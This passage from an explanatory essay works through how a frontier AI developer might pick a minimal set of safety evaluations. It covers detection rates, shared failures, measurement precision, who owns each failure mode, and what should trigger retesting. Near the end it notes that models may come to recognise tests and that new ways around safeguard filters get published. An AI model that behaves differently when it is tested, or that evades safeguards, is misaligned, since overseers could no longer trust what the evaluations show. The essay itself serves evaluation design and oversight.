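The result also depends on whether the original detection rates already accounted for the shared problem. The calculation above assumes they didn't, as would happen if a developer measured its tests only on days when the recording software was working. The shared problem then lowers the capability tests' true detection rate from 70% to 56%, and most of the damage comes from that drop rather than from both evaluations missing at once.

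If the 70% and 80% rates already include the bad days, the original four evaluations still reveal about 80% of hidden capabilities and 84% of harm in development. That just meets the limit, so the developer doesn't need the embedded evaluator. The developer should find out how it got those rates before spending 4 more units. Fixing the recording software might also be cheaper than paying someone to work around it.

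### How much carelessness can the set absorb?

A new evaluator may also make the existing ones less careful. The next table shows, for the set of five evaluations that costs 15, how far the detection rate of the most useful evaluation for each failure mode could fall before the set's detection rate dropped below 80%. Only one rate changes at a time.

| Failure mode | Most useful evaluation | Detects now | Can fall to |
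|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden capability | E1 Internal capability tests | 70% | 69.3% |
| Harm in development | E3 Internal review of training logs | 80% | 41.0% |
| Weak safeguards | E5 External safeguard tests | 70% | 40.5% |
| Bad update | E6 Monitoring after release | 80% | 68.2% |

The people reviewing training logs have the most room for error, because the embedded evaluator does much of the same work. They could miss 59% of faults instead of 20%, and the set would still meet the limit for harm in development. The capability testers could miss only slightly more than they do now before the set failed to meet a limit.

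In the hospital trial, the less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone. If evaluators were affected as much, the log review's detection rate would drop from 80% to about 63%, and the set would still reveal 85% of harm in development. But the capability tests' detection rate would drop from 70% to about 56%, and the set would reveal only 76% of hidden capabilities.

The developer could replace the internal capability tests with the external ones, which would raise the cost by 1, to 16. As long as outside testers avoid the shared recording problem, the set would reveal 83% of hidden capabilities, and the external tests could fall from 60% to about 53% before the set was no longer sufficient. That seems worth the extra cost. The cheapest sufficient set has little margin for error, so a developer that isn't sure of its numbers should usually buy a slightly larger one.

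### Evidence that comes too late

In the example so far, monitoring after release gets full credit for every failure it finds. This makes sense for a bad update, which can't be found before it exists, but much less sense for a dangerous capability. By the time monitoring finds one, the public already has the model, and any harm during development has already happened.

Suppose again that all the evaluations are independent, and that the developer now counts only evidence from before release for the first three failure modes. The original four evaluations would reveal 78% of hidden capabilities, 82% of harm in development and 76% of weak safeguards, so they fail on two of the three. The cheapest way to fix this is to add the external capability tests, which raises the figures to 91%, 84% and 83% and the total cost to 14.

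If the internal capability tests and the log review also share the recording problem, the developer needs all six evaluations, at a cost of 18. A minimal set can therefore include every available evaluation, and a developer that hopes the procedure will justify running fewer tests may find that it has to run more.

### How good would the numbers have to be?

The result also depends on the limit. If the evaluations are independent and monitoring again gets full credit, raising the limit from 80% to 85% raises the cost of the cheapest set from 11 to 14. At 90%, no combination is enough, because all six evaluations together reveal only 89.5% of bad updates. The developer would then have to improve an evaluation, invent another, or make a weaker claim.

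Measuring detection rates precisely enough would be difficult. In the original set of four, the internal capability tests have to reveal at least 65.3% of hidden capabilities. If the developer planted 100 such capabilities and the tests found 70, the true rate could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. The developer would have to plant about 360 to be reasonably sure that a measured 70% meant a true rate above 65.3%. For the set that costs 15, which requires a rate of at least 69.3%, the developer would have to plant about 14,000.

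Planting 14,000 dangerous capabilities is impractical, but a developer can still use the procedure to find which estimates its decision depends on. In this example, it should spend its measurement budget on the internal capability tests and worry much less about whether the embedded evaluator finds 10% or 20% of bad updates.

The example can't show that a real developer should choose these evaluations. The embedded evaluator looks like a poor first choice mainly because of its made-up cost of 4 and made-up 30% chance of revealing a hidden capability. Different guesses would produce a different set. The calculation also ignores false alarms, applies the same limit to a leaked weapon recipe as to a rude reply, and leaves out any failure mode that nobody listed.

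Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and the table at least makes that easier. An outsider who thinks the log review reveals only 50% of harm in development can change one number and see that the original set of four no longer meets the limit. Outsiders would find it much harder to challenge a developer that says only that its testing was extensive.

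### Owners and triggers

In the example, detecting each failure mode depends on several evaluations. If each evaluation has an owner but no failure mode does, the head of capability testing can truthfully report that the team did its job while nobody notices that the set now reveals only 72% of hidden capabilities. It makes more sense to give each failure mode an owner, who is responsible for the combined detection rate and can ask for another evaluation when that rate falls too low.

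Someone also has to check the owners. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that their systemic risk management is adequate. A board could reasonably ask for the table of detection rates and for evidence behind the two or three most important rates.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a way to tie evaluations to decisions. A model passes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and needs a safety review before each move. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's judgments, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In the worked example, the developer would have to finish the log review before staff started using the model, and the safeguard tests before customers did. Without such deadlines, a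 developer could run every evaluation in its set and still get the results too late to use them.

The owner also needs to know when an estimate is out of date. New tools, fine-tuning and newly published ways around safeguards, which UK AISI lists among its reasons to retest a model, would each change different parts of the table. If someone publishes a new way past filters, the 70% for external safeguard tests becomes doubtful, but the estimate for the log review may still hold. The developer can then repeat only the safeguard tests.

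Changes in the evaluations should also count as triggers. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further work. If a model begins to recognise the internal capability tests, their detection rate could easily drop below 69.3%, and the owner should assume that the set has failed until someone shows otherwise. The owner should assume the same if an outside evaluator withdraws from a minimal set, and so should choose a replacement in advance.
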